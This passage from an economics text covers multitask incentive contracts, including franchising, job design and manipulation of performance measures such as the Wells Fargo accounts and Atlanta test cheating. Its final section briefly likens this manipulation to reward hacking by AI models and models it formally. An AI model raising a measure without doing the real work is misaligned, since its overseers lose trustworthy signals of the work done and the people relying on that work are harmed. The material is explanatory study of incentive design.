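Oil companies may also have strategic reasons, separate from the operator's effort, to leave a station independent. Slade (1998) examined these reasons in *Strategic Motives for Vertical Separation*, using contracts from the same city. If they are stronger for some kinds of station than others, they could explain part of the difference.

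### Ownership as a reward for looking after an asset

A second reward can also come from owning something. A delivery driver makes deliveries and looks after a van, but nobody can measure exactly how much value a year of careful driving preserves. The van's owner gets that value when the van lasts longer or sells for more, so having the driver own it rewards care that the company cannot measure.

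Holmström and Milgrom use this idea to explain why firms usually give employees weaker incentives than they give independent contractors. In their model, an employee works with the firm's asset and a contractor works with their own. Both divide their time between producing output, which the firm can measure with some error, and maintaining the asset, which it cannot measure. The agent's costs are the same as in the home renovation example. Both activities matter enough that if the agent splits the hours they would work without extra pay between the two, the result is worth more than the best they could do with only one.

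If the company owns the van and pays for each delivery, the driver makes deliveries and neglects the van. A fixed wage avoids this, as it did with the home contractor. If the driver owns the van and earns nothing for deliveries, the driver spends too much time on the van or uses it too cautiously, so the company has to pay for deliveries. An employee should therefore get a fixed wage, and a contractor should get a positive rate for output whenever contracting is the better arrangement (Proposition 2 of the 1991 paper).

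The choice between a contractor and an employee depends on risk. A contractor bears the uncertainty in the asset's value as well as the error in measured output, while an employee on a fixed wage bears neither. Without uncertainty, a contractor who receives the full value of the output does everything efficiently, which an employee never does in this model. As either kind of uncertainty grows, or the agent becomes more risk-averse, the contractor's advantage shrinks and employment eventually becomes better.

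In the quadratic example with C₁₂ = 0.5, the best rate for deliveries is 0.286 if the company owns the van and 0.571 if the driver does. Surplus is 0.095 higher than under a fixed wage if the company owns the van, and 0.381 higher, less ½rσ₂² for the risk in the van's value, if the driver does. The driver should therefore own the van if rσ₂² is below 0.571.

Holmström and Milgrom note that with a general quadratic cost function, an employee's rate need not be zero but is always lower than a contractor's. By the formula above, this holds only if output and care are substitutes. The two may be complements if using an asset well also keeps it in good condition. With C₁₂ = −0.5, the best rate for output is higher for an employee (0.857) than for a contractor who owns the asset (0.571). Ownership is then worthwhile over a wider range of risk, up to rσ₂² = 1.714, because care also increases output.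 A firm that sells an asset to its workers should therefore find out how the tasks interact before deciding whether to raise or lower the rate for output.

### Company salespeople and independent representatives

Some of the evidence for the ownership result comes from Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronic component makers, which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. Holmström and Milgrom report that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales, whether because of team selling or costly record keeping. Many firms used both arrangements, so firm size probably does not explain the choice.

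In this case, the asset is the customers' goodwill. An independent representative benefits from loyal customers, and so also needs a strong commission to keep selling. If individual sales are hard to measure, that commission exposes the representative to a lot of risk, and the firm does better to hire employees and give them weaker incentives.

However, the one-task formula also gives a lower rate when the measure is noisier, so this evidence can't distinguish between the two models. A later study by Anderson is a better test. Firms were more likely to use their own sales force when non-selling work, such as promoting new products, was important. An independent representative gains nothing from work that benefits only the manufacturer, so has no reason to do it. Employers' ability to stop their staff from selling other firms' products may also explain this result, but that is part of choosing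 which tasks to allow.

### Franchised outlets and company-run ones

Fast-food chains offer a sharper contrast because they run very similar restaurants under different contracts. When Holmström and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their outlets and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept what was left after covering the costs of the business. The manager of a company-owned outlet typically had no explicit incentive based on profit or sales.

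If the chain adjusted one pay rate to local conditions, we would expect many rates between these extremes. The ownership model explains the gap. A franchisee gains from the outlet's long-term value and so needs strong incentives to look after current sales too. A salaried manager has no such stake, so a large reward for current sales could lead the manager to neglect the outlet's future.

The gap could also exist because tailored contracts are expensive to write and manage. Chains usually offer every new franchisee the same terms, and differences between chains account for about 85% of the variation in royalty rates and fees, according to a study described by Lafontaine and Slade. They show that a chain limited to two contracts would franchise the outlets that gain most from strong incentives and run the others itself. Researchers can therefore learn about incentives from the choice to franchise,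 even when the terms hardly vary.

Their reviews also explain why two sets of studies seem to disagree about monitoring. Studies of sales forces find that firms keep the work in-house when performance is hard to measure, while studies of franchising find that chains franchise outlets that are hard to monitor. The sales-force studies measured how well sales reflect a person's effort, whereas the franchising studies mostly measured the cost of checking on the agent directly, for example by the distance from headquarters to the outlet. A chain that can visit often and see whether the kitchen is clean can base part of the agent's pay on what it sees and rely less on sales. In their model with rσ² = 1 for sales, the best rate on sales is 0.5 without direct checks and 0.333 with checks as precise as the sales figures.

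*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* also collects more direct evidence on jobs with several tasks. Restaurant chains run more of their outlets themselves when the outlets cook on site and offer table service, perhaps because more can go wrong if a manager concentrates on sales. Drug companies contract out clinical trials that mainly produce data, but trials that also produce new knowledge stay in-house, where pay depends less on measured output.

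Chains with more valuable brands own more of their outlets, which is consistent with two explanations. One is that strong incentives for local sales may draw franchisees away from protecting the brand. The other is that the chain itself has to advertise and maintain standards, and it has more reason to do so if it keeps a larger share of the income.

### Why are riskier outlets more often franchised?

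Both the one-task formula and Proposition 2 imply that greater risk should favour salaried managers, but most of the evidence suggests the opposite. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* lists seven studies of risk in retailing and sales. Five found that firms ran fewer of their own operations where risk was higher, and the results of the other two were not statistically significant.

Part of the problem may be the way researchers measure risk. They rarely have data on the risk an individual outlet faces, so they use variation in sales or the share of outlets that close, often for a whole industry. Franchisees may also cause some of the variation themselves. They know the local market and have a strong reason to respond to it, so their sales may rise further in good times than a salaried manager's. A chain that mistook this variation for measurement error and put it into the formula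 as σ² would set the rate too low.

Another explanation is that people who mind risk less choose riskier work. A 2011 study of sales forces by Lo, Ghosh and Lafontaine found that less risk-averse salespeople earned higher commission rates. Firms set one rate for a whole team, so the researchers argue that firms with risky sales jobs offer high commissions and attract people willing to accept them. In the formula, a lower r would then offset the higher σ².

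The idea that chains franchise to pass risk on to franchisees is less convincing. It would make sense only if the chains were more risk-averse than the franchisees, and in that case they could sell the outlets outright for a fixed price, which they rarely do.

Canice Prendergast offers a different explanation in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002). In a predictable setting, a firm knows what needs doing, so it can assign the tasks and check that the worker does them. In an uncertain setting, the worker may know better than the firm what to do. The firm then leaves the decisions to the worker and pays for results to discourage misuse of that freedom. On this view, uncertainty raises the best pay rate by making the worker's judgement more valuable, an effect missing from a formula in which the firm already knows how much each task is worth.

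Similar results from sharecropping suggest that franchisees' responses to local markets are only part of the explanation. Tenants' decisions probably cause less of the variation in output than franchisees' decisions do, yet riskier crops do not lead to the weaker incentives that the simple model predicts. Allen and Lueck suggest that the cost of measuring output may be the reason, because a tenant who owes the landlord a share of the crop can gain by under-reporting it.

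## Grouping tasks, limiting them and choosing who does them

An employer who cannot tie pay to part of a job can still decide which tasks the job contains, what else the worker may do during the day, and whom to hire. These choices affect how much the employer has to rely on the pay rate. As with pay, the right choice depends on whether the tasks make each other easier or compete for the worker's time.

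### One person for each task

Holmström and Milgrom study job design with a model of two identical workers and many small tasks. How burdensome workers find the job depends only on the total time they work, not on how they divide it among tasks. The firm measures performance on each task with some error and can divide the tasks between the workers however it likes.

In this model, the firm should never make two workers responsible for the same task. Suppose two workers share tasks A and B equally. A worker puts time into a task only if the rate for it matches the worker's marginal cost, say 0.5. With rσ² = 1, a rate of 0.5 on one task carries a risk premium of 0.125. The firm pays this premium for each worker on each task, or 0.5 in total. If one worker takes all of A and the other all of B, their hours and marginal costs stay the same, but the firm pays only two premiums, or 0.25.

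The employer next decides which tasks to group into one job. All the tasks in a job must pay the same for an hour's effort, or the worker would spend the whole day on the best-paid one. A badly measured task is therefore expensive to include in a job with strong incentives.

The example in the table has two precisely measured tasks (rσ² = 0.2), which need 0.35 units of time each, and two noisily measured tasks (rσ² = 2), which need 0.15 each. A worker's marginal cost equals the total time worked.

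| | One precise and one noisy task each | Precise tasks to one worker, noisy tasks to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Time worked | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Pay rate on each task | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Total cost of effort | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Total risk premium | 0.55 | 0.278 |
| Total cost | 0.80 | 0.568 |

Separating the tasks raises the cost of effort slightly, because the workloads become unequal, but it halves the risk premium. Holmström and Milgrom prove that when the firm can measure some tasks better than others, the best way to divide them always gives the workers unequal jobs, even though the workers are identical. One worker gets the easily measured tasks, stronger incentives and more work.

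In his Nobel lecture, Holmström mentions a 2011 proposal by the economist Derek Neal to apply this idea to schools. Specialist teachers would be responsible for social and other hard-to-measure skills and would not be judged by narrow test results. The teachers who prepare students for tests could then have strong incentives without drawing effort away from those skills.

Many tasks can't be separated like this. The person who makes a part also determines how well it is made, so a factory can't make one worker responsible for quantity and another for quality. Holmström and Milgrom also note that their model ignores correlation between measurement errors. If two tasks depend on the local economy, giving them to different workers spreads the risk and lets the firm compare the workers' results.

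Rotating workers through a job also helps to show how hard the work is, because one worker's results can be compared with another's. But Holmström points out that if results arrive late, the first worker's pay has to depend partly on what happens during the second worker's turn. Both workers then bear the risk of the same task, as they do when they share it.

### Why complements belong in one job

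Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their job design model rules out complementary tasks, because every task takes time from every other. We can use their more general cost function to see what changes when tasks are complements in cost.

In the example used for equation (7), one worker does both a measured and an unmeasured task. Compared with a fixed wage, the best pay rate raises the surplus by 0.857 if the tasks are complements and by 0.095 if they are substitutes. Now suppose the employer splits the tasks between two workers, and effort on each task starts from the same unpaid level as before. The best rate for the worker on the measured task is 0.5, which raises the surplus by 0.25. The worker on the unmeasured task gets a fixed wage and does nothing extra.

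Splitting the job therefore more than doubles the gain from incentive pay when the tasks are substitutes, but cuts it by about 70% when they are complements. The employer would also have to hire a second worker. On the farm, the shepherd and the fence mender would both have to walk the fence line, and paying for repairs would no longer improve the care of the sheep.

Holmström and Milgrom point out that complementarity in value has no similar effect on job design. A restaurant needs both good cooking and clean tables, but this alone is no reason for the cook to clean. It can become a reason if pay depends on the joint result, as with the all-or-nothing tasks discussed earlier.

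Other models allow workers to help one another, which the rule of one person per task excludes. In a 1991 paper that Holmström and Milgrom describe as complementary to theirs, Hideshi Itoh worked out when an employer should keep workers to their own tasks and when it should encourage them to help each other.

### When one measure covers both tasks

Employers often have a single measure that reflects several tasks, such as a shop's profit. If they split the tasks between two workers, they pay both based on the same noisy figure, so they have to compensate both for the same risk.

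Itoh (1994) studied two equally valuable tasks that are substitutes in cost. According to Kragl and Schöttner's summary in *Wage Floors, Imperfect Performance Measures, and Optimal Job Design*, he found that if the tasks compete only weakly, one worker should do both, because the employer then pays only one risk premium.

This trade-off can be calculated for a measure equal to e₁ + e₂ plus an error. With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = B₁ = B₂ = rσ² = 1 and no unpaid effort, the best contract with two specialists gives a surplus of 0.5. With one worker, the surplus is

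2/[(1 + C₁₂)(3 + C₁₂)]

If the tasks are independent, a single worker produces a surplus of 0.667, which is already more than two specialists produce. Splitting the job produces a larger surplus only if C₁₂ is above 0.236. If C₁₂ is −0.5, a single worker produces 1.6, more than three times as much as two specialists.

Kragl and Schöttner argue that splitting a job may also help when the performance measure gives its tasks the wrong weights. In their fast-food example, a restaurant's profit reflects sales well but understates the value of cleanliness, because a dirty restaurant also damages the reputation of the chain's other branches. A worker who does both tasks for a share of profit will clean too little. If the chain splits the tasks between two workers, it can correct this by offering the cleaner a larger bonus.

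This can outweigh mild complementarity. Take two equally valuable tasks with C₁₂ = −0.2 and workers who don't mind risk. If the measure weights the tasks correctly, one worker produces a surplus of 1.25 and two specialists produce 1. If the measure responds ten times as strongly to one task as to the other, one worker produces 0.86, while the specialists still produce 1 because each has their own bonus. The second specialist is then worth hiring if the income needed to attract each worker is below 0.14. But with C₁₂ = −0.5, one worker produces at least 1.5 however badly the measure weights the tasks.

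A minimum wage favours larger jobs. Without one, an employer who offers a generous bonus can recover some of the cost by lowering the fixed wage. A high enough minimum wage prevents this, which costs the employer more with two workers than with one. In the model, the employer gives up specialization even before the minimum wage reaches what workers could earn elsewhere.

Kragl and Schöttner quote a 1997 *Wall Street Journal* report about a Popeyes restaurant in Philadelphia whose manager cut hours after a minimum-wage rise. One person then set up the registers, started the biscuits and did odd jobs, and cleanliness suffered. The example fits the model, but employers have simpler reasons to cut hours when wages rise.

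Kragl and Schöttner mention two other models in which complementary tasks may lead to combined jobs, Zhang (2003) and Hughes and colleagues (2005). The conclusion therefore does not depend on a single set of assumptions, although a badly weighted measure can reverse it when the complementarity is weak.

### Sharing customers between salespeople

In *Teams versus individual accountability*, Corts (2007) explains why a firm might make workers jointly responsible even when it could judge each one separately. Two salespeople serve two customers, and each customer needs both selling and after-sales care. The firm can measure only the sales to each customer. It can give each salesperson one customer, or have one person sell to both customers while the other provides the after-sales care.

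If each salesperson handles one customer, their pay depends on only one noisy sales figure, but the firm has to use a single rate to encourage both selling and care. If the firm divides the tasks, it can set one rate for the seller and another for the person providing care, but each then bears the risk in both customers' sales.

Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable, but one affects measured sales γ times as much as the other. With rσ² = 1 and no distortion (γ = 1), individual responsibility gives a surplus of 1.33 and the team gives 1. The team is better once γ exceeds about 3.5. At γ = 4, it gives 1.44, compared with 1.39 for individual responsibility.

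Corts also finds a case where the firm should do the opposite of what Holmström and Milgrom recommend. If one customer's sales are easy to measure and the other's are very noisy, the firm should split the well-measured tasks between the workers. The recommendations differ partly because each of Corts's measures covers two tasks, so a worker responsible for both well-measured tasks would still favour the more visible one. His workers also do nothing without incentive pay, so putting someone on a fixed wage in charge of the badly measured tasks achieves nothing.

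The choice between the two models therefore depends partly on whether workers would do some of the unmeasured work anyway. The basic version of Corts's model also assumes that doing one task doesn't make another easier or harder. If knowing a customer well makes both selling and after-sales care easier, the firm has another reason to keep that customer with one person.

Pay seems to follow the way firms organize work. Corts cites Dunlop and Weil's 1996 study of American clothing manufacturers, in which 98% of firms with traditional assembly lines used individual piece rates and none used group incentives. Among firms organized in teams, 80% used group incentives and 30% used individual piece rates.

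### Why strong pay goes with freedom

Workers can also spend time on activities that benefit only themselves. Holmström and Milgrom assume that an employer can ban such an activity but can't easily limit it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule that allows them for 2% of the day.

Holmström gives the example of a worker who can work equally well at home or in the office but has more distractions at home. If the worker received the full value of their output, the employer could let them decide how to spend the day. When the worker receives less than that, they spend too much time on private activities.

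Suppose an hour of work is worth $30 to the firm, but the worker earns only $12 for it because the measure is noisy. The worker could spend an hour collecting a child from school, which is worth $39 to them. They could also build furniture, which is worth $42 for the first hour, $15 for each of the next three, and nothing after that.

In the model, total working time depends only on the pay rate, so every hour of private activity replaces an hour of work. At $12 an hour, the worker would collect the child and spend four hours on furniture. The school run brings $39 of benefit and displaces $30 of work, so the firm should allow it. The firm gains too, because it can offer a lower fixed wage to someone who values this freedom. The furniture brings $87 of benefit but displaces $120 of work, so the firm should ban it.

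The firm bans the furniture because the worker would spend too long on it, even though the worker values any given number of hours on it more than the same time on the school run. At a rate of $20, the worker would stop after one hour, and the firm could allow the furniture as well. A higher pay rate therefore makes rules less necessary.

Allowing private activities also raises the best pay rate, because higher pay can then draw time away from them. Consider an example where rσ² = 1, an hour of work is worth 1 to the firm, and the worker's marginal cost rises one for one with total time. The best rate is 0.5 if the firm bans all private activities. If the firm allows one private activity whose marginal value to the worker falls one for one with the time spent on it, effort responds twice as strongly to pay and the best rate rises to 0.667.

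A noisy measure lowers the best pay rate, which makes it worthwhile to ban more activities. On this account, bureaucratic rules are a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. Salespeople on commission should have more freedom during business hours than officials on fixed wages, and people working from home should receive more performance pay.

In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom said only that the prediction about home working seemed to fit casual observation. Holmström also accepts that firms have other reasons for requiring people to come to the office at set hours.

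The argument for bans assumes that private activities compete with work. A lunchtime run might make the afternoon's work easier. The two would then be complements in cost, and an employer who banned the run would get less work.

### Choosing pay, ownership and freedom together

Holmström and Milgrom (1994), in *The Firm as an Incentive System*, combine these ideas with their theory of ownership. They propose that strong performance pay, ownership of assets by the worker and freedom from direct controls are complementary instruments, so using one makes the others more worthwhile. If so, the three should tend to appear together.

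In the sales forces discussed in the previous section, independent representatives have all three, including the freedom to sell other firms' products, while employees have none. Holmström describes the two arrangements as separate, coherent systems.

Complementary instruments are different from complementary tasks. In the 1994 model, the instruments are complementary because the tasks compete for the salesperson's attention.

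In the delivery driver example, where deliveries and care of the van are substitutes (C₁₂ = 0.5), raising the pay rate for deliveries from 0.286 to 0.571 lowers the surplus by 0.095 if the company owns the van and raises it by 0.095 if the driver owns it. Strong pay for deliveries and ownership by the driver are therefore complementary instruments.

If the tasks are complements (C₁₂ = −0.5), the result reverses. Raising the rate from 0.571 to 0.857 increases the surplus by 0.095 if the company owns the van and reduces it by 0.095 if the driver does. Ownership and strong pay are now substitutes, because either can encourage both tasks. An employer with complementary tasks should therefore not assume that the two should be used together.

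Holmström learned about mismatched instruments in his first job, as a planner at the Finnish company Ahlstrom. He suggested that its factories pay for investment funds at a price set partly by a market-like process. He now thinks this attempt to bring the market inside the firm was misguided, because strong financial incentives can do a lot of harm there. Firms usually do better with weak incentives supported by rules and careful job design.

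Michael Raith, an economist at the University of Rochester, models why firms hire employees rather than contractors. In his model, whether the worker has several tasks and whether the firm owns important assets matter much less than earlier work suggested.

### School grants and teacher bonuses in Tanzania

If firms use two practices together, that doesn't show that the practices reinforce each other, since a third factor might lead firms to adopt both. Researchers can test this better by assigning each practice at random, alone and in combination.

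In a 2019 study, Isaac Mbiti, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues tested school grants and teacher bonuses in 350 Tanzanian primary schools. They gave 70 schools a grant for each student, offered teachers in another 70 a bonus for each student who passed basic tests, and did both in a third 70. The remaining 140 schools received neither. The bonuses covered maths, Swahili and English in the first three grades.

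After two years, the grants alone had not improved test scores, and there was only some evidence that the bonuses alone had. In schools with both, students scored about 0.23 standard deviations higher on a test that did not affect teachers' pay. This gain was significantly larger than the sum of the gains from each programme alone.

This is strong evidence that grants and bonuses were complements in these schools, probably because bonuses motivate teachers to use new materials well and the materials make their extra effort more productive. The comparison doesn't show whether the teachers' own tasks were complements, because a grant is not a task.

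### Splitting a bonus between health workers and supervisors

Another trial tested how to divide a bonus between workers and their supervisors. Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Incentives in Multi-layered Organizations*, introduced a new piece rate in 372 teams of a public health programme in Sierra Leone. Each team had seven to ten frontline workers and one supervisor. The researchers compared paying the piece rate entirely to the worker, paying it entirely to the supervisor and splitting it equally.

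Splitting the payment worked best. *Financial incentive schemes in public health* (2021), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that the increase in household health visits was 61% larger with sharing than when either side received the whole payment. The published version, *The Allocation of Incentives in Multilayered Organizations* (2025), says that sharing raised visits by 61% compared with one-sided payments, which could mean that total visits were 61% higher, a larger effect. For example, if a one-sided payment raised visits from 10 to 14, sharing would raise them to about 16.4 under the first reading and 22.5 under the second. Sharing was also the only scheme that improved health outcomes.

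A simple model shows why the split could matter. Suppose that the worker and the supervisor share a piece rate of 1, and that effort e costs each of them ½e². If output is the sum of their efforts, it is 1 however they divide the piece rate. If output also includes half the product of their efforts, each makes the other more productive. An equal split then produces 1.56, while giving the whole piece rate to one person still produces 1 because the other does nothing.

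The result could also arise with independent efforts, because two moderate incentives can produce more than a single strong one if the marginal cost of effort rises faster and faster. In *The allocation of incentives in multi-layered organizations* (2022), Deserranno and her co-authors therefore also estimate a model of how the teams provide services. They attribute the result to strong complementarity between worker and supervisor effort, together with limited side payments.

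If nothing prevented it, a supervisor who received the whole bonus could promise part of it to the workers, with the same effect as sharing the bonus from the start. Such side payments were rare, so the initial division of the bonus affected the results.

Different people exert the efforts in this trial, so the efforts complement each other in joint output, not in one agent's costs. This matters for pay because both people earn money from that output. An employer who rewards only the frontline staff may therefore gain less than expected if their work depends on an unrewarded supervisor.

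### Hiring someone who cares about the unmeasured task

When one person has to balance several goals, the employer can't divide the job, but it may be able to hire someone who already cares about the goal it can't measure well. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, find that the best candidate may care about this goal more than the employer does.

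In their model, a manager divides a resource, such as money or time, between social impact and profit. The manager knows more than the firm about how productive each use would be. The firm can pay for measures of both, but the measure of impact is worse. The share that the manager gives to impact is

m + (α₁g₁ − α₂g₂)/c

Here m is the share the manager would choose without incentives, α₁ and α₂ are the pay rates for measured impact and measured profit, and g₁ and g₂ are how much a unit of the resource adds to each measure. The manager's cost of departing from m rises with c.

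Higher pay rates make the manager respond more to g₁ and g₂. This is useful when a measure follows the real result closely, so the firm should set a higher rate for profit. But the higher rate also leads the manager to favour profit on average. The firm can offset this by hiring someone with a larger m, which lets it keep the higher rate.

For example, suppose measured profit has a correlation of 0.9 with real profit, and measured impact has a correlation of 0.1 with real impact. All standard deviations are 1, and departing from their preferred share is equally costly for the firm and the manager (c = 1).

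| | Manager who shares the firm's preferences | Best manager for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share the manager would like to give to impact | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pay rate for profit | 0.317 | 0.35 |
| Pay rate for impact | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| Average share for impact, relative to the firm's preference | −0.133 | 0 |
| Surplus from incentive pay | 0.152 | 0.165 |

The biased manager receives stronger profit incentives and, on average, chooses the share the firm wants. The surplus from incentive pay is only about 9% higher, so a firm would have little reason to replace a good manager who shares its preferences.

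*Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) uses a closely related model and describes cases where the firm should choose a manager who shares its preferences. This is best if the manager has no useful private information, or if the performance measures are either unrelated to real results or reveal them perfectly. It is also best if both measures are imperfect but equally good, because the firm then has no reason to favour one goal in the contract.

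In the 1991 model, when tasks are substitutes, the firm protects the unmeasured task by paying less for the measured one or by giving the tasks to different people. But in the 2026 models, the manager's own preferences protect the badly measured goal, so the firm can pay more for the other goal. High profit incentives at a company with a social mission might therefore be a sign that its managers care about the mission, not that the company has abandoned it.

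The two approaches are closer than they appear, because a manager's concern for impact works much like the second reward in the previous section, such as a waiter's tips. The formula for that case also shows that the advice stops applying when the tasks are complements in cost, because an agent who already cares about the unmeasured task should then get a lower rate for the measured one. The 2026 models can't include this case, since in them any resource the manager gives to impact is taken from profit.

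Their prediction also differs from that of a 2016 model by Bénabou and Tirole, in which the firm can't observe how much each worker cares about the unmeasured task. In that model, workers who care more choose contracts with the same or weaker incentives for the measured task, because strong incentives would draw them away from work they value.

Competition for managers also complicates the prediction. Chaigneau and his co-authors find that firms with poor measures of impact hire the managers who care most about it. A profit-minded manager is more likely to join a firm that measures impact well and rewards it strongly. That firm needs strong profit incentives to balance its impact incentives, so the profit-minded manager may get the higher rate for profit. If firms can't observe preferences directly, managers may exaggerate their commitment to a cause, or to profit, to get the job.

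So far, the evidence consists of patterns that the models can explain. Companies announce broad social purposes but tie most executive incentives to the share price, and hospitals base their chief executives' pay mainly on financial results. The same pay data also fit critics' view that such purposes are window dressing. Measuring managers' preferences before they are hired could help distinguish between the two explanations. Another test is whether firms choose less mission-driven managers after their measures of impact improve, as the 2026 models predict.

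## When the measure can be raised without doing the work

So far, effort on the measured task has always been worth something to the principal. But agents can often raise a measure in ways that are worth nothing, as when a teacher corrects students' answers after a test. This is called manipulation, or reward hacking when an AI model does it. An agent looks for the easiest way to raise the measure. When tasks are complements, the easiest way includes doing more of the principal's other work, which is why paying for the measured task is worth more. But it can also include manipulation.

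### Paying for two activities when only one has value

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström describes a measure x = e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is real work and e₂ is manipulation. The principal values only e₁ but can't tell the two apart. Suppose a unit of real work is worth 1, the measure has no error, and the agent's cost is ½(e₁² + e₂²).

Raising the measure by x through real work alone costs the agent ½x². Splitting the increase equally between real work and manipulation costs only ¼x², because the marginal cost of each activity rises as the agent does more of it. At a pay rate of α, the agent does α units of each. The principal gets α in value, the agent's effort costs α², and the surplus is α − α². The best rate is ½, which gives a surplus of ¼. If the principal could pay for real work directly, the best rate would be 1 and the surplus would be ½.

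At a rate of 1, the agent does the ideal amount of real work but also an equal amount of manipulation, and the cost of the manipulation uses up the whole surplus. Holmström points out that lowering the rate slightly below 1 must therefore help, as it did in his example of sales and reputation. The principal bears the cost of the waste, just as it bears the risk premium.

In this example, each one-unit increase in the pay rate raises the measure by 2, compared with 1 if the agent could do only real work. A principal who looked only at the measure would think the incentive was working unusually well.

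Agents differ in how willing they are to manipulate the measure. Holmström mentions that some may dislike doing so on moral grounds, which we can treat as a higher cost. If manipulation costs the agent four times as much as real work, the best rate rises to 0.8 and the surplus to 0.4. If it costs a quarter as much, they fall to 0.2 and 0.1. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, shows more generally that when agents differ in which tasks they find easy, the best contract for the same job varies by agent, and the best measure can too.

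### When the second activity helps the real work

When the two activities are complements in cost, with C₁₂ = −0.5, the agent's cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂² − ½e₁e₂. The agent can then raise the measure by x at a cost of only x²/8 by putting equal effort into both activities. The table compares this case with independent activities and with substitutes.

| | Complements (C₁₂ = −0.5) | Independent (C₁₂ = 0) | Substitutes (C₁₂ = +0.5) |
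|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of raising the measure by x | x²/8 | x²/4 | 3x²/8 |
| Best pay rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Surplus at that rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Surplus if the principal could pay for e₁ directly | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of possible surplus achieved | 75% | 50% | 33% |

The best rate is the same in all three columns because half of every increase in the measure comes from real work. The surplus differs because the agent's costs differ.

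When the tasks are complements, the second activity is only partly manipulation. Consider a technician whose pay depends on the number of repairs plus the number of entries in a service log. An entry repairs nothing, but good notes make the next repair quicker. Even if the firm paid only for repairs, the technician would write half an entry for each one, because that takes the least effort overall. With equal pay for both, the technician writes one entry per repair, and the extra half is padding.

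Banning the log would give the firm a surplus of 0.5, no more than it gets by tolerating the padding. So before forbidding an activity that looks like manipulation, a principal should check whether the ban would make the real work harder.

In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, Budde (2006) uses the same example to show that a measure open to padding can be better than one that tracks value exactly. Suppose the firm can count either repairs alone, with an error variance of 1, or repairs plus log entries, with an error variance of 2. Counting repairs alone is always better if the activities are independent, but if they are complements, the combined count is better when the technician's risk aversion r exceeds 4 (2 in Budde's version, where effort costs twice as much). The combined count responds three times as strongly to pay, so the firm can use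 a lower rate and expose the technician to less risk.

### Measures that point in a different direction from value

George Baker developed a general way to describe how far a measure departs from what the principal wants. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a version with two tasks, in which value is f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ and the measure is g₁e₁ + g₂e₂. If the tasks are independent and equally costly, and the agent doesn't mind risk, the best pay rate is

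α = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

If we draw (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) as arrows, the rate equals the length of the first divided by the length of the second, times the cosine of the angle between them. The lengths are only a matter of units, since a firm that counts sales in cents instead of dollars can divide the rate by 100 and change nothing. The angle matters much more because, as Budde shows, the share of the possible surplus that the principal can achieve is the square of the angle's cosine.

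In Holmström's case, value points along (1, 0) and the measure along (1, 1). The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the principal achieves half of the possible surplus. If an hour of manipulation raised the measure three times as much as an hour of real work, the measure would point along (1, 3), the best rate would fall to 0.1, and the principal would achieve a tenth of the possible surplus. When the tasks affect each other's costs, the angle alone doesn't determine the share. In the complements column above, the angle is still 45 degrees, but the principal achieves three quarters.

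In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a measure by its distortion and its risk, and argues that many problems in designing real contracts are trade-offs between the two. Removing the error from a distorted measure does not remove the distortion.

Baker's earlier paper (1992) reaches a similar result without a second task. The agent is risk-neutral and, as Holmström notes, learns something about the situation before acting. Suppose an hour's effort always adds 1 to the measure, but adds 1 to value on only half of all days and nothing on the rest. Only the agent knows which kind of day it is, and can therefore manipulate the measure by doing ordinary work on days when it is useless. The best rate is again ½, and the principal again gets half of the surplus that paying for value directly would bring.

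Gibbons also uses Baker's work to argue that a measure is useful for pay if it leads the agent to do valuable things, rather than if it is highly correlated with value. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because both follow the business cycle, yet a manager who earns a bonus on this year's earnings may neglect the long run. For the same reason, a close match between measure and value in old records is weak evidence that the measure will work well for pay. In Holmström's example, an agent on a fixed wage has no reason to manipulate the measure, so it would track real work perfectly until the principal began basing pay on it.

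### False accounts and altered answers

Holmström's main example of manipulation is Wells Fargo, an American bank known for careful lending and good customer service. In his account, which draws on a 2016 case study by Brian Tayan, the bank gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers, which was very profitable for years. As the bank tightened its sales goals and measured performance daily, some managers began opening accounts without the customers' knowledge.

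The false accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million and cost customers an estimated $2.50 each. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties, roughly 70 times what it had earned from the accounts. Thousands of employees were fired or resigned, and the chief executive also resigned. Holmström thinks the damage to the bank's reputation was by far the largest cost.

This case differs from the simple model in two ways. First, the manipulation was harmful as well as worthless. If each unit of manipulation does harm worth d, the best rate in the example with independent activities falls from ½ to (1 − d)/2. The rate reaches zero at d = 1, when a false account does as much harm as a real one does good.

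Second, the problem appeared only as the pressure grew, possibly because most people won't cheat for a small reward. Suppose that fear or conscience adds 0.6 to the marginal cost of manipulation. The agent then does only real work until the rate reaches 0.6. Above that, each increase in the rate adds equal amounts of real work and manipulation. The best rate is 0.6, which gives a surplus of 0.42 out of a possible 0.5. The principal could not work out where this limit was from years of honest results at a lower rate.

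Holmström describes cheating in the Atlanta public schools as an unintended consequence of the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which put pressure on American schools to raise test scores. Some schools had extraordinary gains and losses in scores within a single year. An investigation found cheating on the 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, with 178 teachers and principals correcting students' answers. In 2015, 11 educators were convicted of racketeering, and some went to jail. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper mentions a teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students test answers to improve her performance rating.

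A teacher who changes students' answer sheets raises their scores without teaching them anything, whereas teaching to the test still gives students something of value. A score gain that disappears the next year is a useful clue to cheating, because what a student has learned usually carries over.

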